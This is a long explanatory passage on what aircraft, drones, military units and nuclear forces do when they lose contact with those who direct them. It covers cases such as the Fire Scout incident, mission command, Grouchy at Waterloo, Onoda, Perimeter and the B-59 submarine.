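The rule's weak point is the last message before the failure, because the rule refers to the last clearance *received* and the controller may not know which one that was. Pilots normally acknowledge a clearance by repeating it back. If the controller assigns 8,000 feet and hears nothing, the aircraft could be at the old altitude or the new one. The controller only needs to keep other traffic away from both altitudes, though this leaves less airspace for that traffic.

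Being predictable has disadvantages for the pilot too. In the example, the aircraft burns fuel circling at Dale for eight minutes, although the runway may be empty. A pilot who skipped the wait might meet another aircraft on the same approach, sent there by the controller, who expected the approach to be clear until 15:30.

Pilots can also try to reduce the uncertainty by setting the aircraft's transponder, a device that replies to radar, to code 7600, which signals radio failure. A controller who sees the code knows why the pilot is silent, but the FAA warns that the aircraft may be outside radar coverage. Meanwhile, the pilot should try the previous frequency, other ground stations and the emergency frequency, all at once if possible. If contact returns, the pilot no longer needs the default.

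The FAA acknowledges that it is "virtually impossible" to write rules for every case of radio failure. It expects pilots to use good judgment in situations the regulation does not cover, and they may break the rule as far as an emergency requires. For example, a pilot who is short of fuel does not have to circle at Dale. This freedom makes the aircraft less predictable when following the plan would be most dangerous to the people on board.

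### When a drone loses its operator

Engineers use the term "lost link" when an uncrewed vehicle loses its control connection to its operator. A drone that loses its link has nobody on board to look for a gap in the cloud or decide that the situation has become an emergency, so people must build those judgments into its software before takeoff or leave them out. Drones flying in a group can also lose contact with each other.

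Many drones that lose radio contact return home, typically by flying in a straight line at a preset height. A drone that its operator steered around a crane on the way out may hit it on the way back if the crane is taller than that height. The drone may also run out of battery flying into a headwind, or arrive over open water if its operator launched it from a boat that has since moved.

Loitering, or hovering or circling in place, gives the link time to recover. It suits a brief fault, but a drone that has lost contact behind a hill will stay out of contact while it hovers there. Loitering also uses battery power that the drone may need to get home.

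Landing at once avoids the journey, but the drone comes down on whatever is below it, which could be a motorway or a lake. Ending the flight is more drastic, because the drone cuts its motors and falls, perhaps under a parachute. This stops an aircraft that cannot navigate from drifting into a town, and over an empty field it may destroy only the drone, but over a busy street it could kill someone.

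Designers can combine these options in stages. A drone might hover for thirty seconds, then fly home, and land early if its battery runs low. The best sequence depends on the place, so an operator who moves from farmland to a city should change it. Anyone else would need to know both the sequence and its timing to keep out of the way.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. Its operators lost the link about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to FlightGlobal. A Navy spokesman explained in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* that a program should then have brought the helicopter straight back to the airfield to land. Instead, it flew 23 miles north and northwest, into the restricted airspace around the capital. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted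 Airspace* reports that the Navy said the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington.

The operators regained control of the Fire Scout by switching to another ground station. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that they then landed it at Webster Field, part of the naval air station, and that there were no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft. The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an "unfortunate user action" contributed. The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts and opened an inquiry, according to Federal News Network's *U.S. Navy drove violates airspace*.

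The designers had sensibly programmed the Fire Scout to return to the airfield if it lost contact, but it didn't. In busier airspace, that could have been worse than having no known default, because a controller who trusted the programmed return would have cleared the path back to the airfield, perhaps by moving other aircraft into the path the Fire Scout actually took.

Lost-link software is also hard to trust because it rarely runs, and the operator usually cannot correct it when it does. Testers could expose some faults by deliberately cutting the link, provided they had another way to reach the aircraft. The second ground station turned out to be such a backup, much like the spare receiver on a Voyager spacecraft. The Navy was testing the Fire Scout for surveillance, but on an armed drone the software would also have to control what happens to the weapons.

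### What the drone rules require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), in its version of 1 May 2025, sets design requirements for seven classes of drone, C0 to C6, none heavier than 25 kilograms, but does not prescribe one lost-link procedure for all of them. Drones in classes C1, C2, C3, C5 and C6 must have a "reliable and predictable" method of recovering a lost link. If that fails, they must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people in the air or on the ground. Tethered drones are exempt in all of these classes except C1.

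The other two classes have lighter requirements. Drones in every class must come with instructions that describe what they do when the link fails, and this is the only requirement for C0 drones, which weigh less than 250 grams. C4 drones are allowed almost no automatic control. They can have lost-link assistance, but only if their flight controls can move to a position fixed in advance.

C5 and C6 drones must warn the remote pilot when the link is likely to fail, and again when it does. The pilot must also have a way to force the drone down that does not depend on its automatic flight control system. Tethered C5 drones are exempt from both requirements. With an independent control, a fault like the Fire Scout's would not by itself stop the operator from bringing the drone down, as long as the command to descend still got through. For C6 drones, the manufacturer must also state how far the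 drone is likely to travel after that command, so that the operator can keep a large enough area below it clear.

These requirements make a drone predictable mainly to its owner. The manufacturer chooses the method and describes it in the manual, but the pilot of a passing helicopter will not have read it. Section 91.185 makes an aircraft more predictable to others because it gives all pilots the same procedure.

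In the United States, most commercial drones still cannot fly beyond the operator's sight under current rules (Part 107), according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A rule proposed in August 2025, Part 108, would make such flights routine. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for losing contact with a drone. They would also have to report losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that lead to flights into unauthorised areas. These reports could give designers some of the figures they lack, including how often links fail and how often drones then behave unexpectedly.

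The proposal was not yet a final rule on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks federal rules, had been reviewing it since 10 July, and that the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December.

Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, an industry commentary, objects that the proposal sets no threshold for "adequate" coverage, and suggests requiring the control link to be available more than 99% of the time. That would allow up to 36 seconds of lost contact in an hour. Thirty-six one-second gaps would probably be harmless, but in a single 36-second gap, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 720 metres out of contact with its operator. A threshold for the longest gap would better indicate how often the lost-link default will have to take over.

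Under the proposal, drones would also carry equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. This could protect crewed aircraft even if their pilots cannot predict what a drone will do, provided the equipment works without the lost link. The FAA also envisions outside data services that help keep aircraft apart, but a drone that has lost all its connections could not use them.

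Publishing a drone's default response to losing its link lets people exploit it, a risk that matters less for a pilot in cloud. A thief who knows that a parcel drone lands when it loses its link can jam it over an empty car park and take the parcel. The proposal would require manufacturers to protect drones against deliberate interference, but designers should still consider who benefits if the default is easy to trigger. Returning to a guarded depot may be a better public default than landing on the spot, even if the flight back is longer.

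## Military units cut off from headquarters

Many armies explain the purpose of an operation beforehand, so that a unit that loses contact with headquarters can work out what to do next. A pilot who loses radio contact in cloud follows a procedure that fixes the route, the altitude and the time. Armies can't write a similar procedure for a company of 150 soldiers in battle, because the enemy is trying to disrupt the company's plans.

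The US Army calls this approach mission command. The current edition of its manual, *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), requires subordinates to follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. If there is time, they should then tell their commander what has changed and recommend a response. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity would pass while they waited, they must depart from their orders. Anyone unsure whether to ask or act should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent. Because this is a duty, a captain who does nothing because no new order came may be failing in it.

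In June 2026 the Army closed the center that had helped shape this doctrine for 16 years. Stenson (2026) reports in *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* that the center's staff and duties are moving to Combined Arms Command, whose commanding general said the doctrine would persist.

### What still guides a unit in silence

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and its end state, the situation the commander wants when the operation is over. It may also list key tasks that the force as a whole must carry out to reach it. Commanders write the statement themselves and deliver it in person if they can. According to the manual, soldiers two levels down should easily remember it, and anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. The rest of the order gives each unit its task, the reason for the task and the minimum it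 needs to coordinate with others, but leaves the method to the unit.

Suppose a company has orders to seize a bridge by 06:00, but its radio stopped working at 04:30. At 05:30 the captain reaches the river and finds that the bridge has collapsed into the water.

| Part of the order | What it contains | What follows now that the bridge is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Seize the bridge by 06:00 | The company cannot do this |
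| Purpose | Get the brigade's vehicles over the river before enemy reserves arrive at noon | Another crossing would do |
| End state | The brigade is on the far bank with an open route behind it | The crossing must be able to carry supply trucks too |
| Limits | Stay south of the railway, because artillery will shell the ground north of it | The captain cannot use the nearest ford, which is to the north |
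| Priorities | Open a crossing first, take prisoners last | The company lets a retreating enemy platoon go |
| Conditions for changing the plan | If the bridge cannot carry vehicles, find another crossing and warn the brigade | The captain can start searching without permission |

Scouts find a usable ford two kilometres to the south. The captain moves most of the company there, leaves a few soldiers at the ruined bridge, and sends a vehicle back along the road to redirect the brigade.

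Under the manual, subordinates should consider whether an action will further the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the whole operation. Guarding the ford meets both conditions. If the brigade has already switched to another route, the company has wasted a morning. Crossing the river immediately and attacking the far side would be much riskier, because the company might have to fight there without tanks or artillery while the brigade crossed somewhere else. The manual lists river crossings among the operations that may need tighter central control, because several units have to coordinate their actions.

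The captain's choice depends mostly on the purpose of the task. If the company had been sent to seize the same bridge to stop the enemy from crossing, the enemy's route would already be gone, and the captain should guard the ford instead of opening it for the brigade. The captain could not work out which to do from an order that contained only the task.

Even a good statement of intent doesn't solve every coordination problem. The brigade knows what the captain wants to achieve, but it can't predict which ford the scouts will find. A neighbouring company with the same intent might choose the same ford and leave another unguarded. The vehicle on the road is therefore an important part of the captain's plan.

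### The German origin

The US manual traces mission command to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, follows the historian Stephan Leistenschneider in dating its origin to 1858. That year Prince William, the new regent, ordered Prussian generals to oppose premature interference by superiors, because it prevented officers from learning independence. Faster-loading rifles soon made dense infantry columns too vulnerable, so middle- and lower-ranking officers had to direct troops who were more spread out.

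Critics accepted that subordinates needed some freedom but feared that too much would stop units from massing their troops and fire in one place. The German army adopted the new approach in its 1888 field manual, but the argument continued into the next century. German commanders also considered indecision worse than a wrong action, so an officer who lost contact had a reason to act, even at the risk of being wrong.

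Stahel also draws on Marco Sigg's research, which suggests that German practice differed from its reputation. In the three Second World War divisions that Sigg examined, junior officers seldom acted without consulting a superior, partly because better communications let commanders supervise them closely. A 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5%. Senior commanders, by contrast, often used their independence to exceed their orders or even act against the intent behind them. Some claimed to be following an order "to destroy the enemy", a purpose so broad that it could justify almost any attack. An order's limits therefore matter as much as its purpose, particularly when nobody can call the unit back.

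### Grouchy and the sound of the guns

On 17 June 1815, the day after defeating the Prussians at Ligny, Napoleon sent Marshal Grouchy after them with nearly a third of the French force. According to Shannon Selin's *Marshal Grouchy in America*, he was to prevent them from joining the British. Shortly before noon the next day, Grouchy and his generals heard cannon fire, possibly from Waterloo. Grouchy refused to march towards it, citing his orders. Selin adds that he was conscious that Napoleon had criticized Marshal Ney for not following orders two days earlier.

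General Gérard then asked to go with his own corps. According to *Grouchy the Invincible* (Adventures in History Land, 2015), Grouchy replied that it would be an unpardonable mistake to split the force across the river Dyle. He received a report that the Prussians had crossed the river at Wavre to get closer to the British, but took it as proof that they were retreating north. He attacked their rearguard at Wavre and won, while the main Prussian force reached Waterloo and helped defeat Napoleon.

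Grouchy carried out his task, but it did not achieve its purpose. Messengers could still reach him, but too slowly to help much. O'Keeffe, in *Waterloo*, describes a dispatch that Napoleon's chief of staff sent at one o'clock and Grouchy received at five. It described the battle as *engagée* (begun), but Grouchy insisted for the rest of his life that the word was *gagnée* (won).

People have argued ever since about who was to blame. Shannon Selin's *What did Napoleon say about the Battle of Waterloo?* quotes Napoleon complaining of "the imbecility of Grouchy". A review of Andrew Field's history of the campaign, quoted on LibraryThing, instead blames Napoleon for not giving clear orders to a newly appointed subordinate. Historians also dispute whether Grouchy could have arrived in time, since the battlefield was about 20 kilometres away over muddy roads.

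If Napoleon never made the purpose clear, Grouchy had little to go on except the task. Even if Napoleon did make it clear, his treatment of Ney may have taught Grouchy to follow the task. According to the US Army manual, subordinates use initiative more willingly when they believe their commander will support their decisions.

### New Orleans and the treaty

British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, General Edward Pakenham led a British assault on American lines near New Orleans. The British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured, and Pakenham was among the dead.

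The War of 1812 was still under way when the British attacked New Orleans, although people often describe the battle as fought after the war had ended. The Treaty of Ghent ended hostilities only once both governments had ratified it, and the United States did so in mid-February 1815. Lord Bathurst, the British war secretary, had instructed General Edward Pakenham to keep fighting until he had official word that the American president had ratified the treaty, so faster news of the signing might not have stopped the attack.

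Bathurst's condition protected Britain if the Americans refused to ratify. It also meant that the army had to continue fighting if it heard nothing. The treaty had to cross the Atlantic to Washington for ratification, and the news then had to travel to the Gulf coast. A truce from the date of signing might have saved those lives if the negotiators had set the date far enough ahead for ships to deliver the news.

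Historians disagree about whether the battle changed anything. Some argue that Britain would have kept New Orleans if it had won, because it questioned the American purchase of Louisiana from France. Others point out that the treaty required each side to return captured territory. The British returned a fort near Mobile that they had captured in February, shortly before they learned of the peace. This supports the second view, though a small fort was much easier to give up than New Orleans.

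### An order with no end date

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to Lubang, an island in the Philippines, to fight as a guerrilla. His commanders ordered him not to surrender or take his own life. They promised to come back for him but gave him no end date. Onoda fought on with three companions. One left in 1949, and the other two died in clashes in 1954 and 1972. The group reportedly killed as many as 30 islanders.

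Aircraft dropped leaflets announcing the surrender, and search parties left Onoda newspapers and letters from his family. He had trained in intelligence work and expected the enemy to forge such messages, so he took them for tricks. In 1974 he told a young Japanese traveller who had found him that he would stop fighting only on the orders of a superior. His former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, flew to Lubang and read out an order releasing him from duty.

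An agreed password for the end of the war might have worked, because Onoda had trouble telling real messages from forged ones. His commanders could also have set an expiry date on his orders, much as some computer systems grant authority only until a fixed time. But if the enemy had learned the date, it could have waited for the orders to expire.

Onoda's account is disputed. Shin Ikeda, who ghostwrote his memoir, later published a book challenging the heroic version, and islanders have objected that admirers forget the people the group killed. If Onoda suspected the war was over, the missing end date explains less of what he did, though it still gave him a reason to carry on.

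### Commander's intent for machines

Autonomous vehicles may soon need the same kind of orders. The US Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) calls for units to receive autonomous systems in large numbers, and an enemy can jam the links that control them. In *Commander's Intent for Machines* (2025), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Army officer Corbett proposes loading drones with a machine-readable version of commander's intent before launch. Corbett concentrates on key tasks because software can follow them more easily than a general statement of purpose.

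In his example, a unit sends out drones with a ranked list of enemy equipment to find and a set of areas to search. Jamming then cuts the drones off from their operators. Each drone visits the areas in turn, compares what its camera sees with the list, and works out the map coordinates of any match. If it has no satellite navigation, it estimates its position from motion sensors and the terrain. It then flies back to where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it can report. The operator passes the target to the artillery and gives the drone a new task.

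The case for this is that jamming would no longer make a drone useless, and that an operator could change the mission by editing a list of tasks instead of writing a new flight plan. In 2025 Corbett thought the necessary technologies existed, but no single military drone combined them. Researchers had shown that software could extract tasks from written intent, but had done little work on military orders.

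An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) goes further and proposes building command authority into the whole system as constraints, weights and rules that vary with the circumstances. The constraints would match the limits in the captain's order, and the weights would match the order's priorities.

### Whether software can share a commander's judgment

Commander's intent works among soldiers partly because they share knowledge and trust that are mostly absent from an order's list of key tasks. A captain looking for a river crossing already knows what a brigade's vehicles weigh, what counts as a usable ford, and how this particular commander feels about risk. The US Army manual treats competence, trust and shared understanding as conditions for mission command, and units build them through years of training together.

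Corbett's drone also follows something close to a conventional mission plan. It has a search list, a sequence of areas and a rule for going home, so it can continue without its operator, but it can't tell when the plan no longer serves its purpose. If a bridge had been destroyed, a drone sent to photograph vehicles on it would circle over the wreckage, while a scout who knew that the commander wanted to find out where the enemy was crossing would look for a ford.

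One reply is that many missions don't need that much judgment. Corbett chose reconnaissance, where a drone that searches the wrong place usually wastes only time and battery. He argues that autonomy is easier to control when tasks are specific and have a clear end. Designers can also add conditions, such as searching five kilometres upstream if the bridge is missing, although they have to think of each one in advance.

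A language model may be able to apply a written purpose to situations that the orders don't list. But it would have to run on the drone, because jamming could cut off its connection to a data centre. Commanders would also need to test how it interprets their intent, as they learn in exercises which captains they can trust. Copies of one model should interpret the same words in similar ways, but they may also misunderstand them in the same way.

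### When many units use their initiative

One of the US manual's main examples of the value of initiative is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when strong winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their landing zones. Without waiting to regroup, small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. Some German reports overestimated their numbers tenfold. A roadblock is useful even if nobody else builds one, so these groups could accomplish a lot without knowing what the others were doing.

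Other plans depend on units supporting each other. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) describes how Israeli brigades fought almost independently in 1956, with little more than a mission and their commander's intent. Some succeeded, but the brigades did not support one another and often fired on their own side. Israel coordinated its brigades more closely in 1967 and did far better. This is only weak evidence that coordination made the difference, because Israel's air force also destroyed much of Egypt's on the first morning of the 1967 war.

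A unit can end up isolated even when it correctly follows its commander's intent. At Sedan in May 1940, a German division pushed deep into French territory without orders, as its corps commander, Heinz Guderian, would have wanted. The divisions on either side had stalled, so it held a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks. Guderian rushed tanks across the Meuse just in time to stop a French counterattack. He could do this because he was at the front and still in contact with his staff.

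As with the flood gates, the more units lose contact, the likelier it is that at least one misjudges the situation and attacks alone.

Defenders of mission command can reply that it already allows for this, since subordinates must weigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the operation, and commanders can keep closer control of tasks that need several units. This helps if the order identifies those tasks in advance. The captain could then look for a ford without asking, but would know not to attack across it alone.

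Lythgoe thinks balancing control against freedom is not enough, because shared understanding decays as the battle moves away from what everyone expected. He wants commanders to coordinate their units, share information, let subordinates act, gather their reports, then coordinate again. A unit that has lost contact can't take part in this cycle. The longer the unit is cut off, the more it needs to use its own judgment, even as its picture of the other units becomes less reliable. A commander can limit the problem by setting a time and place to meet if contact isn't restored.

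Corbett's drones do a version of this, searching on their own and then returning to report before anyone fires. But he does not specify what a drone should do if the link never returns. A small drone's battery would soon end the search, but a ground vehicle that could wait for weeks would need an end date in its orders.

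## Nuclear forces cut off from their government

Armies often want a unit that loses contact to use its own judgment, but governments want crews that control nuclear weapons to use almost none, because one crew's mistake could start a war that kills millions of people. If the crews can never fire without a new order, however, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing everyone who could give one.

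*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Peter Feaver and Geers, explains that leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, but never to be used by accident or without authority. Feaver, a political scientist, calls this the always/never dilemma. Many measures that keep the weapons available also make accidental or unauthorized use harder to rule out. Leaders also want civilians to control these weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones, so they cannot simply trust officers to do what seems best.

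### Holding until an order arrives

During the Cold War, US bombers had a fail-safe default of returning to base if they received no order to attack. According to Carter's *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985), they would take off at once on warning of Soviet missiles, since a missile from a submarine near the coast could reach an air base within ten minutes. They would then fly north to points fixed in advance, circle, and wait for a short encrypted order known as the go code. The Air Force called this positive control, because a crew needed a positive order to attack.

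A president could therefore send up the bombers on a doubtful warning and call them back if it proved false. This wasn't possible with land-based missiles, because nobody can recall them after launch.

An enemy could stop the attack by blocking the go code, so the United States built several ways to send it. Carter lists telephone lines, satellites and relay aircraft, including planes that could reach submerged submarines through a trailing antenna several miles long. From 1961, at least one command plane with a general on board was always in the air.

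Other safeguards restrict use of the weapon itself. A coded lock, which the US military calls a permissive action link, keeps a weapon disabled until someone enters a code that the crew does not normally hold. Under a two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a weapon alone. In an American missile launch centre, for example, two officers must turn switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

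A lock stops only people who lack the code. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes for an all-out attack, although most people believed that only the presidents could release them. The two-person rule also has limits, because two officers in the same bunker who receive no messages may reach the same wrong conclusion, just as two identical flood-gate controllers are poor checks on each other.

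### Orders written before the war

In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time for a decision by the president or a successor. Giving authority in advance for use under stated conditions is called pre-delegation. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. In 1968 the plan still provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. That October, President Johnson's advisers recommended that commanders be able to strike one without the other.

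The government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these powers in 1976. Whether any remain is not public knowledge, though Blair presumed in 1993 that they did.

Feaver and Geers argue for pre-delegation partly on legal grounds. Without it, authority would pass down the presidential line of succession to people who might be dead, out of reach or unprepared to run a nuclear war. If command passed down through the military instead, there could be "multiple presidents" as officials lost contact and regained it. Pre-delegation keeps the president legally in charge, and the president can set conditions as narrow as he or she likes.

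The main objection to delegating launch authority in advance is that the commander must already hold everything a launch requires, including any codes. A commander who breaks the conditions can therefore issue an unauthorised order that looks authentic to everyone below. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the US bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. That would have been a first strike, perhaps made while the president was alive and could be reached.

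The case for advance permission is stronger for defensive weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles with nuclear warheads. They must be fired within minutes to be useful, and they would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, which makes them less likely to escalate a crisis than a strike on Soviet territory. Even so, Eisenhower worried about giving officers advance permission to use them over an ally.

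Each new British prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The letter is kept in a safe, and a commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the commander's checks include listening for BBC Radio 4. The prime minister's options reportedly include telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment, or to join an ally's forces. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

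Because the letters are secret, an enemy would still have to fear retaliation even if the prime minister had told the commander to hold fire.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built the best-known fail-deadly system, Perimeter, sometimes called the Dead Hand. It is designed to get a launch order to surviving missiles even if an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut their communications.

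According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet missiles in peacetime could not physically carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a preliminary command that connected the communication channels. Because this command did not launch anything by itself, the leaders could send it on an early warning and then wait for better evidence.

Podvig and Blair agree on most of what would happen next, but not on who or what would make the decision.

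| Stage | What happens | Agreement and dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Advance authority | A reserve command post receives power to order a launch under set conditions | Both describe this; in Podvig's account it comes with the leaders' preliminary command, and in Blair's the General Staff sends it |
| Loss of contact | The post establishes that it can no longer reach the central command | Both describe this |
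| Nuclear explosions | Detectors register explosions on Soviet territory | Both describe this |
| Decision | Someone judges whether to launch, or equipment forms the order automatically | Disputed |
| Command rockets | Rockets fly over the missile fields, transmitting the launch order and unlock codes | Both describe this |
| Launch | Missiles in silos can fire without their local crews | Blair extends this to missiles on trucks |

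A Soviet exercise on 13 November 1984 tested the later stages. According to Blair, a radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket at a test site. The rocket relayed it from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off towards a target area in Kamchatka. Carter's list of American options included a similar idea, in which a rocket would carry a tape recording of the president's order high enough to broadcast it.

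The test does not show whether a person had to approve the order. Blair, who interviewed people who had designed and run the system, reported that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an original plan that was more automatic. Once the leaders had activated Perimeter, it would launch the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The planners rejected this because the order to stop might not get through.

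Podvig writes that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and warning the adversary about it. The idea lacked support among Soviet leaders, and according to those documents the system never operated that way. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, also reports that the Soviets drew up a fully automatic design but built a semi-automatic one, with three duty officers in a deep underground bunker.

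The documents make Podvig's version more convincing. But the two accounts may be more similar than they sound, because both put people in the bunker. They differ over whether those people could refuse to launch. Podvig says the extent of the officers' autonomy is unknown. If they were trained to launch whenever certain lights came on, they would be a weak safeguard.

Perimeter still appears to exist. Russian Defense Policy quotes Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, as saying that Russia has modernised it.

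### What silence would mean in the bunker

If a reserve command post lost contact with its government, its officers would have to infer whether the government still existed. Some invented numbers can illustrate this inference. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a surprise attack destroys the government, and that such an attack always breaks contact. Suppose also that ordinary faults, such as a cut cable or a power failure, break contact twice a year.

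In 1,000 years, the officers would expect one silence caused by an attack and 2,000 caused by faults. The chance that a given silence means the government has been destroyed is therefore about 0.05%.

Suppose the force also has a detector that registers nuclear explosions in 99% of real attacks and gives a false signal in one of every 1,000 ordinary silences. Over the same 1,000 years, silence and a detector signal would occur together in an average of 0.99 real attacks and two false alarms. The chance of a real attack would rise to only about 33%. It would reach 98% if a different kind of detector also signaled an attack, assuming that detector was equally sensitive but gave a false signal in one of every 100 ordinary silences.

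| Evidence | Chance that the government is gone | How often faults would produce the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.05% | Twice a year |
| Silence and one detector | 33% | Once in 500 years |
| Silence and two independent detectors | 98% | Once in 50,000 years |

The last row is correct only if the detectors fail independently. If any power surge that sets off one detector also sets off the other, the chance stays at 33%.

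The starting probabilities are different in a crisis. Suppose that in one tense week there is a 2% chance of an attack that destroys the government and a 4% chance that an ordinary fault cuts communications. If an officer then hears nothing, the chance that the government has been destroyed is one in three. But if there is also a 20% chance that the opponent jams or bombs communications without attacking the government, the figure falls to about 8%. An officer who overlooked that possibility would be far too quick to conclude that the government was gone.

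The Soviet procedure required evidence of a nuclear attack in addition to a loss of communication. Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) draws on the notes of Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades in the Soviet body that oversaw weapons programmes. Khromov wrote that leaders could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites gave a false alarm of several American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation and reported the alarm as false. He is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war, but the Russian Nuclear Forces Project argues that nobody would have launched on the satellite alarm alone, because no warheads had exploded. If that is right, the requirement to wait for explosions was a second safeguard.

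### B-59 and the practice depth charges

On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 had lost contact with Moscow, and US ships had surrounded it and were dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes these charges as the size of hand grenades. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that had set out for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo, but the Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear weapons. The Americans had sent Moscow an explanation of their signals, which Peace News reports reached B-59 before it lost contact. Even so, the crew could not easily tell a practice charge from a real one.

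The most famous account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a signals intelligence team on board. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes temperatures of at least 45°C, men fainting in the bad air and about four hours of pursuit. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. After an especially loud blast, he ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo, shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there." After consulting Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, he decided to surface.

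Other accounts place the greatest danger after B-59 had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another of the four submarines, told the National Security Archive (2022) that low-flying American aircraft had startled Savitsky into ordering a dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer blocking the narrow stairway delayed Savitsky. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called him back. In this version, the order never reached the torpedo officer. Peace News, summarising the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that two other officers remembered orders to prepare the torpedo both before and after the submarine surfaced.

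Arkhipov's only known public account, the 1997 talk *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, mentions neither an order to prepare a nuclear torpedo nor any part in stopping one. He recalls that an aircraft's searchlights blinded the captain, who could not give any orders until he saw that the plane was firing past the submarine. But Arkhipov was angry that a newspaper had published the story, and he had reason to protect the navy's reputation.

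None of these accounts establishes that Arkhipov vetoed a launch. Burr and Blanton note that the other submarine commanders doubted that Savitsky gave the order Orlov describes, and the National Security Archive points out that the people who described the scene on the tower did not witness it. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that an exhausted captain considered using the torpedo and Arkhipov helped calm him.

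The rules on board are also uncertain. Peace News says Savitsky needed the agreement of both Arkhipov and Maslennikov. On B-130, another of the submarines, the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo reportedly warned the captain that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Podvig writes that the Soviet navy gave crews custody of such weapons and that Soviet weapons did not yet have coded locks. If so, only the officers' discipline enforced either rule.

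The explosions were poor evidence of war because they had the same cause as the silence. The American ships hunting B-59 kept it underwater and out of radio contact, and they were also dropping the charges. An officer who treated the silence and the blasts as independent signs of war would have counted one fact twice. Surfacing gave the crew better evidence, since they could see that the Americans were not trying to sink them.

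### Whether a fail-deadly default prevents attacks

The argument for fail-deadly designs is that an enemy expecting retaliation may never attack, even though retaliation cannot undo an attack.

A leader who trusts such a system can also risk waiting, as Soviet leaders could after sending the preliminary command. They could accept heavy losses because they needed few launchers to survive. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Without a backup like Perimeter, a leader facing a doubtful warning would have a stronger reason to launch at once.

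The likelihood of a surprise attack limits these benefits. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, a new default can't prevent more than one attack every 1,000 years on average. If it halves the danger, it prevents one every 2,000 years, and it does more harm than good if it causes mistaken launches more often than that, assuming that an attack and a mistaken launch are equally terrible. In the bunker example, launching on silence and one detector would do more harm than good, because faults would produce that evidence once in 500 years. Requiring two independent detectors would make mistaken launches rare enough for the default to do more good than harm.

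Nobody can measure such small rates from experience. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They could not have tested whether the system would meet that target under nuclear attack. Some faults appear only in use. In 1980 a faulty component at the US air defence command centre in Colorado generated false reports of Soviet missiles. Carter notes that the reports were not plausible, partly because the numbers changed erratically, and warns that a subtler fault in a tense period could be more troublesome.

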